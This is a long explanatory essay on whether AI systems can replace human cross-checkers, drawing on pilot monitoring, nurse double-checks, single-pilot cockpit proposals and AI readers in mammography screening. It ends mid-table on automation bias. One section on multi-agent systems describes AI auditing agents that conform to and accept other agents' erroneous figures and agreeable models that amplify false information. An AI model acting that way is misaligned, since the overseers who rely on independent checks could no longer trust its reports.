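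The 18% figure probably understates how well crews catch errors that matter. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier set of cockpit observations in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they dealt with 63%. The earlier cockpit observers probably did not record deviations as minor as those Berman recorded. On Berman's flights, someone corrected 14 of 18 errors in setting the autopilot's control panel, but only 1 of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences on 31 of the flights and found that 89% of deviations did no more than slightly weaken a safeguard. But 44 left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed. Berman was the only observer, so nobody can tell how reliably he counted.

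Rank also mattered. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations of the first officer flying the aircraft, but first officers who were monitoring caught only 12.1% of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often. Bell and Kozlowski (2011), in *Collective Failure*, describe a clear case of a first officer keeping quiet. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines flight touched down at Burbank 44 knots too fast and ran off the end of the runway. The first officer knew the approach was wrong but did not mention it because he believed the captain was correcting it.

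### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that the practice began in the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors.

When two nurses double-check a medicine, the check can be independent or primed. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the medicine without being told what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some of the answer, such as the name of the drug. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes engineering failures in which one failure induces another from those in which an outside cause produces both. A primed check is open to both problems, because the second nurse may accept the first one's mistake or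 misread the same label. An independent check removes only the first problem, since both nurses can still misread the label.

Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did one for 36 (1%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). For the other 231 (6.5%), they did an incomplete check or none. The team found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

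After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the team estimated that a double-check multiplied the odds of an error by 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall in the odds to a 21% rise. Primed checks seem to have prevented few errors. Nurses made only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about their effect.

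Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop making double-checks mandatory, but does not mention that optional double-checks in the same study were associated with fewer errors. Double-checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to make one for 416 of them. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 among the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nearly all these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives a colleague a reason to look carefully. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

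Other evidence is limited. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, or about one fewer error per 1,160 medicines. A second check took 6.4 minutes on average in Sydney. At that pace, hospitals would spend about 124 hours of nursing time to prevent one error.

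*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the 13 studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Two of the three good-quality studies did link double-checking to fewer errors (NursingCenter, 2019). In response to the review, ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argued that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously.

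Randomized trials avoid the bias that can arise when people choose whether to check. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports the sepsis simulation described earlier, in which 7 of 21 pairs of nurses caught the dosing error with a double check, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to use a single check. The second check may have helped a good deal, even though most pairs using it missed the error, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

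Westbrook's team then ran the first trial of whether independent checks work better than single ones. In the trial, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If two nurses each missed 33.7% of errors independently, the pair would miss only 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337), but the pairs missed 22.3%. Putting these rates into the formula for two checkers gives an *r* of about 0.49, close to what nuclear analysts call high dependence.

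Errors that were hard for both nurses to see explain only part of this, because some nurses also tried less hard in pairs. Westbrook reports that the first nurse in a pair was 10% less likely to detect an error than a nurse checking alone, which is consistent with the pair as a whole catching more. Only experienced nurses benefited from double-checking, catching 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with independent double-checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

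A recorded double-check may involve little checking, so a second signature does not show that anyone looked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, the typical participant carried out one of the seven items in a double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure.

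Westbrook also cites Leah Konwinski and colleagues' study of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors and deaths did not increase. How reassuring this is depends partly on how the hospital learned of its errors.

### Why a count of detected errors can mislead

After a patient's heart surgery, an evening nurse noticed a bag of lidocaine, an anaesthetic that also steadies the heart's rhythm, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents clots. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient since the heparin was prescribed. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, opened a 1996 paper with this case and asked whether some hospital teams catch such errors better than others. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her results.

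Edmondson studied eight units in two hospitals and found more detected drug errors in units whose staff rated their manager and unit more highly in a separate survey. She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days across the units. Their rank correlation was 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with ratings of the unit's performance.

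Good coaching is unlikely to make nurses careless. Edmondson explains that a unit's detected errors depend on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient days and reports 90% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%. The records will show 18 errors in the first unit and 4 in the second, so the second will look more than four times as safe even though it makes twice as many errors.

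Other parts of the study support this explanation. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with coaching, but the correlation for errors that investigators also found in the charts was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had not seen the error data, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the detected error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

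The study covered only eight units, so the correlations are imprecise, and Edmondson acknowledges that it cannot separate actual errors from detected ones. Better-led units may have made fewer errors, as she suspected, or just as many. Either way, if a hospital introduces double-checks and its error count falls, the checks may have prevented errors or made staff less willing to report them. A count of errors caught has the same weakness, because the better-rated units in Edmondson's data also had more recorded interceptions.

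Researchers still use reported errors to judge double-checks. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that the odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs as in units that double-checked the preparation of all drugs. But units that did not double-check preparation did not differ significantly from those that double-checked it for all drugs. If double-checks explained the differences, the units without them should have had the highest odds. Differences in reporting could explain this pattern.

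### Whether shared knowledge is at fault

Defenders of overlapping knowledge can reply that none of this evidence counts against it. Seifert and Hutchins considered all four conditions of detection necessary, so they would not expect knowledgeable colleagues to catch errors if they aren't looking. On this view, the pilots and nurses failed because they paid too little attention or lacked independence. Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, notes that teams can watch for more signs of trouble than one person can and draw on more kinds of expertise. But they also face barriers that reduce their alertness and hide early signs, so Klein concludes that they are not necessarily better than individuals at detecting problems.

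The cockpit observations mostly support the defenders. Both pilots are trained to fly the aircraft, so lack of knowledge can hardly explain why crews corrected only 1 of 113 omitted verifications. The first officer at Burbank knew enough to recognize the problem and noticed it, but did not speak up. Nurses in the Sydney hospital made nearly all their checks in the primed way, but only the voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors. If the voluntary checks did reduce errors, the most likely reason is that nurses took them more seriously.

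Some failures are harder to explain this way. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could have caught before the drug was given, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the error. They may have been rushed or swayed by a colleague's answer, or they may not have known what was right. Bell and Kozlowski describe a medical student who saw a surgical team member insert a catheter without first sterilising the site. She was paying attention, and nobody had told her what to expect. But she was new to the unit and assumed that the procedure was different for children, so she kept quiet, and the patient developed an infection. More overlapping knowledge could have helped her.

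Knowledge and attention are also harder to separate than the defenders suggest. Dismukes and Berman think pilots overlook a wrong setting partly because they have seen the right one so many times. In Westbrook's trial, experienced nurses presumably knew more than their junior colleagues but caught fewer errors in single checks. A checker who knows the job well may see what is usually there, like a bearing taker who reads the number everyone expects.

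Enforcing independence did not solve the problem either, since the pairs in the trial still missed 22.3% of the errors. Most nurses in the trial also said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. The Sydney hospital's written policy explained step by step how to make an independent check and why independence was important, but its nurses made one for only 1% of the doses that required it.

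## The case that AI members remove the overlap

Opponents of replacing crew members with AI systems argue that a colleague who knows the job catches some errors that nothing else would, like the novice's wrong turning point at sea. They add that an organisation could lose this protection without noticing, because on the ships it was a side effect of how the Navy trained its sailors. They hold this view despite the studies of pilots and nurses, which might suggest that a crew loses little when it gives up a human checker. Pilots on routine flights caught only about 11% of deviations by checking each other, and pairs of nurses still missed more than a fifth of planted errors.

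"Replacing a crew member" can mean three changes. An organisation can abolish the position so that fewer people do the same work, as when the plotter on a ship's bridge starts taking the bearings as well. It can give the position to an AI system and leave everyone else in place; for example, a system might take the bearings and pass them to a human plotter. Or it can give several positions to copies of one model, which might take the bearings, plot them and review the result. Each change has a different effect on the four conditions of detection: access, knowledge, attention and perspective.

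### Removing the second pilot

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial passenger jets. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, which would let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so airlines could put fewer pilots on long flights. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval between 2019 and 2022. Airbus argued that new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase".

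EASA commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, used surveys, interviews and two simulator experiments to examine situations such as a fuel leak, an engine failure and a storm ahead. They call cross-checking "one of the cornerstones" of flying with more than one pilot. They concluded that in many of these situations, a lone pilot would need a system or procedure to replace cross-checking.

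Knowledge is the condition least affected, since both the pilot on duty and the one asleep know how to fly the aircraft. But nobody else can see what the lone pilot is doing, and that pilot also has to fly, navigate and handle the radio, which leaves less attention for checking. Pilots can check their own work, but they do so with the same understanding of the situation they had the first time. An airline that abolished the second seat altogether would eventually lose knowledge too, because first officers learn to be captains partly by flying alongside captains.

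One of the simulator experiments showed what a crew can lose when a pilot flies alone. Lone pilots had to deal with a passenger's medical emergency, and one of them made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together using FORDEC, a standard method in which a crew goes through the facts, the options, and their risks and benefits before deciding, and checks the result afterwards.

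This was a single error, and Rutten and colleagues give no rate for the same mistake among full crews, so it cannot show how much risk a lone pilot adds. More reassuringly, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did without one. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and a pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

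Rutten and colleagues thought that an aircraft system could cross-check some predictable tasks, but that current technology could not do so for every task and decision. Manufacturers had not given them details of their planned systems, so they could not estimate how well these would work. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which leaves open whether better evidence could demonstrate it later.

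It is also unclear how good a replacement would have to be. The pilots' low overall catch rate suggests a system could match a human colleague while catching few errors. But most of the deviations the pilots missed were minor, and they caught a much higher share of errors in setting the autopilot.

The proposal has since stalled in Europe. EASA opened a rulemaking task titled "Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations" in December 2023. In January 2025 it moved the expected decision from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The task's new title refers to "smart cockpits", and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the task as on hold. In September 2026, the US regulator ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna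 Aircraft* (Htin, 2026).

Opponents still take the proposal seriously. A working paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, argued that it would eliminate "a critical layer of monitoring, cross-checking and operating redundancy". In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' unions in campaigning against it, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft.

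### Giving one position to an AI system

If an organisation keeps the position and puts an AI system in it, much more depends on the design, including whether other people can still see or hear the information. On the *Palau*, several people could catch a wrong bearing because they heard the recorder repeat it. A system that sent bearings straight to the chart might make fewer slips, but nobody would hear a wrong one.

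Losing the overlap would sometimes matter little. Rutten and colleagues cite research suggesting that overhearing other aircraft on the radio does little for pilots' awareness during the cruise and may even disturb their thinking. They suggest that written messages from air traffic control could reduce misunderstandings and help a pilot returning from rest to catch up.

The system also needs access to what its human colleagues are doing, which can be hard to provide. Two pilots sitting side by side monitor each other's health without trying to. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues point out that a co-pilot can notice illogical inputs, closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can then ask the other pilot a question. They found no single instrument that measures every aspect of incapacitation.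 Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow to detect a problem during the cruise, when a pilot may not need to make any inputs for a long time.

An AI system may have learned a great deal about every job on the team, perhaps more than a human newcomer would. The greater danger is that the people will come to know less about each other's jobs. If a system took over the telescopic sights on a ship, the current plotters would still know from experience how a bearing goes wrong, but their successors would never learn it. A trial in the first year would therefore make the arrangement look safer than it would be ten years later.

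An AI system does not get tired or bored, although its colleagues may check less carefully once they trust it. It may also fail on different cases from people, which would let it catch errors that a second person would miss. This is the argument for using AI as a second reader of mammograms. So one AI system in an otherwise human crew does not necessarily remove the overlap, provided that people can see its work and still learn the job it does.

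### One model in every position

The objection is strongest when copies of one model fill every position on the team. Each copy can receive the full record of the others' work and none of them gets tired, so access and attention are fairly easy to provide. But the copies share all their misconceptions as well as all their knowledge, and they are likely to take a similar view of the task.

The navigation studies are poor evidence for such a team because the crews' knowledge overlapped only partly. The quartermaster caught the novice's error because the two had enough in common to follow each other's work, but he also knew something that the novice did not. A second novice with exactly the same beliefs would have measured four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance and agreed with the first.

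This argument applies only to errors that look right to anyone with the same beliefs and that no separate measurement exposes. If one copy misreads a bearing of 227 as 237, another copy can still notice the error by plotting the three bearings, because they will form a large triangle even if both copies have learned the same things. How many errors the argument covers is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by measuring how often models fail together and how well a model reviews its own copy's work.

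Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, offer guidance to organisations that run several AI agents, which are models that act through tools. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One failure they describe is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. A misleading invoice that fools the agent paying the bills may also fool the agent auditing the accounts. Another failure is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the work independently. An auditing agent that might have spotted the problem in the invoice accepts the paying agent's figure without checking it.

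These failures need different remedies. Auditing with a different model could help against the misleading invoice, but not if that model also accepts whatever figure it receives. If the auditor can't see the first copy's answer, it can't just agree with it, as when two nurses double-check independently, but both copies might still misread the invoice. An error that neither the first copy nor the auditor catches can spread to every agent that uses the figure.

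Reid and colleagues also describe agents that make wrong assumptions about what other agents know. This can happen even among copies of one model, because one copy may have seen a document that another has not.

The guidance identifies possible failures and suggests how to test for them, but leaves each organisation to judge how serious they are. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found groups of models became more accurate by debating and checking each other's reasoning. It also reviews studies that found models tend to be agreeable, which can suppress useful disagreement, and that groups of them can amplify false information.

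### How a more accurate judge can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a model can be more accurate than each person it replaces and still not make up for its shared errors, though supporters might reply that a sufficiently accurate model would.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human judge or an algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

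In this invented example, only one of three candidates is good. Each of two human judges ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%, so it is more accurate than either judge.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, which include the good one 85% of the time. If they use separate judges, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it hires a weak candidate, and the second firm's judge chooses between her and the other weak one. He ranks her first in 60% of cases and second in 20%, and in half of that 20% the first firm has already hired his top choice, so he picks her 70% of the time. Together, the firms hire her 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time.

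| Rankings the firms use | Chance that either firm hires the good candidate | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate judges | 88% | 44% each |
| One judge and the algorithm | 91% | 40.5% with the judge, 50.5% with the algorithm |
| The algorithm for both | 85% | 42.5% each |

The shared algorithm does worse because when it fails to rank the good candidate first, it ranks her second only half the time, whereas a fresh judge would find her 70% of the time. Yet each firm has a reason to adopt it. The first firm to switch raises its chance from 44% to 50.5%. The other firm, whose chance has dropped to 40.5%, can then raise it to 42.5% by switching too. Both end up worse off than when they used separate judges.

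Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the human judges are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

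The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one of their examples, with three candidates, it lowered the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They also found that the harm depends on how judges err. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

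Hiring differs from checking because the second firm never reviews the first one's choice. But in both cases the second decision-maker has a chance to find what the first one missed, and that chance is smaller if both make the same errors. In the example, one judge and one algorithm do better than any other pair, so it still supports using the algorithm for one of the two decisions. Competing firms would not keep that arrangement, because the firm with the judge gains by switching to the algorithm, but someone designing a team can choose it.

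### Fewer handovers, and overlap by design

Supporters of merging jobs point out that information can get lost or garbled whenever one worker hands it to another. If a task involves five handovers and each goes wrong 2% of the time, about 10% of tasks will have at least one such error. A single person or model that did the whole task would avoid these errors.

However, a handover also gives someone a chance to notice a mistake, as when the plotter receives a bearing. Merging jobs may lower the error rate but raise the miss rate, the share of errors that no one catches. As with the ships' evaluator, the team gains only if the product of the two rates falls.

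Mieczkowski and colleagues gave sets of 20 programming subtasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model. Larger teams generally finished sooner when most of the subtasks were independent. When 16 of the 20 depended on one another, extra copies saved almost no time. This is a good reason not to split up such work to save time, but finishing times do not show whether the larger teams caught more errors.

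The proposal for airliners would add handovers, because the pilots would have to brief each other before and after every rest. An incomplete briefing could leave one of them misunderstanding the state of the flight. In the simulator, crews reported finding it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Having one pilot fly alone from take-off to landing would remove these briefings, but also the option of waking a colleague.

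The other reply is that designers can deliberately create the overlap that arose by accident on the ships. A navy could have its systems announce each bearing aloud, and have novices take bearings by hand often enough to learn how errors occur. A company that uses several AI agents could give the checking agent different information or a different model from the agent it checks.

Models are harder to make independent when they all learn from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish between errors that come from randomness in training and errors that come from gaps in the data. Retraining with fresh randomness can produce a model that avoids the first kind of error, but it cannot supply missing data. Suppose 1% of cases belong to an unusual group. A random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model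 trained on that sample may then get them wrong. With 500 cases, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%.

Cohen and colleagues' proofs concern programs that sort cases into two classes, not language models. But copies of a language model are even less independent than the retrained programs, because they all come from a single training run and share its chance effects as well as the gaps in its data.

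In aviation, developers are already building systems that could do some of a colleague's checking. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes one, FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It is named after the method the two pilots used in the simulator to correct the choice of airport. The developer says the pilot still makes the decisions.

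EASA wants evidence that new cockpit technologies improve safety with two pilots aboard before it considers smaller crews. This keeps the human overlap in place while evidence accumulates, but a benefit with two pilots would not prove that a system can replace one of them. Suppose the second pilot catches 30 of every 100 errors and the system catches 20 different ones. Together they catch 50, so the system makes the flight safer. If the airline then removed the second pilot, the system would catch only 20, fewer than the 30 the pilot caught without it. To judge whether a smaller crew would be safe, EASA would need to know which errors the system catches and which ones only the second pilot catches.

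## The case that an AI member is a better second checker

Breast-cancer screening provides the kind of evidence that EASA lacks about cockpits. In many European programmes, two people separately read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Some hospitals have now given one of these readings to an AI system, and researchers have counted the cancers the system found and those only a person found.

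Supporters of AI checkers argue that two radiologists have had much the same training, so a tumour that one overlooks is often hard for the other to see too. An AI system that learned from millions of images may find different tumours hard. It also doesn't get tired, which matters when the job is reading hundreds of scans a week and only about 6 women in every 1,000 have a cancer to find. And it can read every scan, while many screening programmes are short of radiologists.

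On this view, an AI system could miss more cancers than a radiologist and still be a better second reader. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and *r* is 0.5, about the level in the trial of paired nurses. Together they miss 12%. If an AI system misses 30% of cancers, and its misses are independent of the radiologist's, the two together miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). The system could miss up to 60% before the pair did worse than two radiologists. But this advantage disappears if the AI overlooks the same cancers as people, or if people stop judging for themselves once they can see its answer.

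### How double reading works

*Double reading* means that two people examine the same mammograms without seeing each other's conclusions. In Denmark, each reader calls the scan normal or abnormal, and if they disagree, a highly experienced radiologist who can see both answers decides, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

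One reader's suspicion is therefore enough to get a scan a closer look, but not to recall the woman. Without that closer look, every extra reader would add to the number of healthy women called back.

Double reading still misses many cancers. German screening detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most of the rest are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Some are visible on the earlier scan when radiologists look back at it, but others are not, so no reader could have caught them.

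The idea of replacing one reader with software predates today's AI. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, describes a British trial from 2008 in which one reader using CAD found 87.2% of cancers and two readers found 87.7%. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

### Which cancers each reader finds

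ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, is the clearest test of whether AI and people find different cancers. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of more than 55,500 women, and the radiologists could not see the AI's results while they read. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to a consensus discussion.

Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) reports how many cancers each combination of readers detected: 250 for the two radiologists, 261 for one radiologist and the AI, 246 for the AI alone, and 269 for all three. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist did (269 − 250), and the second radiologist flagged 8 that neither the AI nor the first radiologist did (269 − 261). Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would catch the 19 and miss the 8, for a net gain of 11 detected cancers.

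The AI alone did slightly worse than the two radiologists together, but the first radiologist did better with the AI than with the second radiologist. This is the pattern supporters of AI checkers predict. However, the study could count only cancers that at least one reader flagged, not those that all three missed, so it could not measure how strongly the misses are correlated.

Interval cancers can help because they include cancers that human readers missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a 2026 study, tested two versions of one AI model on past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave its highest suspicion score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught and to 44.5% of the interval cancers. The 44.5% is encouraging, since people had passed all of those scans. But the model was much less likely to give its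 top score to the cancers people hadn't caught than to those they had, so its misses are far from independent of theirs. Part of the difference comes from tumours that were not yet visible to anyone.

The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening caught and 45.0% of the interval cancers. The update therefore improved the model only at finding cancers that people already found. A hospital adding the model to its two human readers would have gained nothing from the update by this measure, even though the model's overall accuracy had improved.

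A top score is also not a decision to recall. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study of 115,973 mammograms, Google's system flagged 25% of interval cancers. It wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the first human reader. The researchers simulated using it in place of the second reader and estimated that screening would detect 17.7% more cancers with 32% less reading time.

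When they then ran the system at 12 hospital sites, they had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan because the new scans differed too much from the old ones. A wrong threshold affects every scan at every site that uses it until somebody notices. Human readers mostly do not pose this risk, because a tired radiologist misreads only the scans in front of them that afternoon.

Radiologists and AI may also miss different kinds of cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists and an AI system read the scans of 220 women in Strasbourg, who had 95 cancers between them. Fifteen of the cancers were missed by at least one radiologist, and 8 were missed by the AI. Four of the 15 showed up only as an asymmetry or a denser patch of tissue, a type the AI never missed. Seven of the AI's 8 misses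 were distinct masses, which tended to be small. With so few cases, this is only a hint of a difference.

A later radiologist agreed with the first reading 93% of the time when a person made it and 80% of the time when the AI made it. The extra disagreement is not necessarily useful, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and rejecting a false alarm lowers agreement without finding any cancer.

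### Trials that gave the AI other jobs

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, groups the uses of AI in double reading into three types. The AI can be an independent second reader, as in ScreenTrustCAD. It can perform triage, deciding how many people, if any, read each scan. Or it can mark images for human readers, who still make all the decisions. The largest randomised trial combined triage and marking.

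That trial is MASAI, which ran in Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

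*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and left radiologists with 44.2% less reading to do. False positives did not rise, as 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. Gommers and colleagues therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do.

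They also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of detected and interval cancers (those found between screenings), so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the rise comes from the extra detections. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, and this kind of improvement would matter most to patients if it is real.

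The German study by Eisemann and colleagues, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI put a "normal" tag on scans it rated as clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see the tag before they read the scan. For scans it rated as highly suspicious, it showed an alert only if the radiologist passed the scan. The researchers call this alert a safety net. Two radiologists still read every scan, and either or both could use the AI.

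PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI, and some used it mostly for scans it had tagged normal. This would have made the AI look worse than it was, since women with such scans rarely have cancer. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that using AI raised detection by 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the extra detections were of a very early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous.

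A Spanish trial went furthest in removing human readers. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of 31,301 women, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, in which nobody read the scans that the AI classed as low-risk, about two-thirds of the total. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr, but they recalled more women.

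| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | Without AI | Effect on recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Read every scan separately, in place of one radiologist | 4.7 | 4.5 | 6% fewer healthy women recalled |
| MASAI | Assigned one or two radiologists to each scan and helped them to find suspicious areas | 6.4 | 5.0 | No significant rise in false positives |
| PRAIM | Tagged scans as normal, and alerted radiologists who passed a suspicious one | 6.7 | 5.7 | No significant change |
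| Spanish trial | Removed low-risk scans from human reading | 7.3 | 6.3 | 14.8% more recalls |

Detection rose in all four, but only ScreenTrustCAD tested an AI as one of two separate checks on every scan. In MASAI, most women had one human reader working with the AI's help. In Spain, most had no human reader, so nobody could catch a cancer that the AI classed as low-risk. These trials are good evidence that screening can do well with fewer human readings, but weak evidence that redundancy remains, because an accurate enough single checker can beat a pair. For example, a checker that misses 5% of cancers alone does better than two people who together miss 12%.

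In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the AI tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Supporters of automation can fairly ask whether radiologists would find more cancers if they spent that time on difficult scans instead.

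### When people follow the machine

The main objection is that a person who sees the AI's answer may simply adopt it. Researchers call this tendency to favour a machine's suggestions *automation bias*. If it is strong, a radiologist and an AI system amount to little more than one checker, even if they would make very different errors working alone.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to almost certainly cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

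| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
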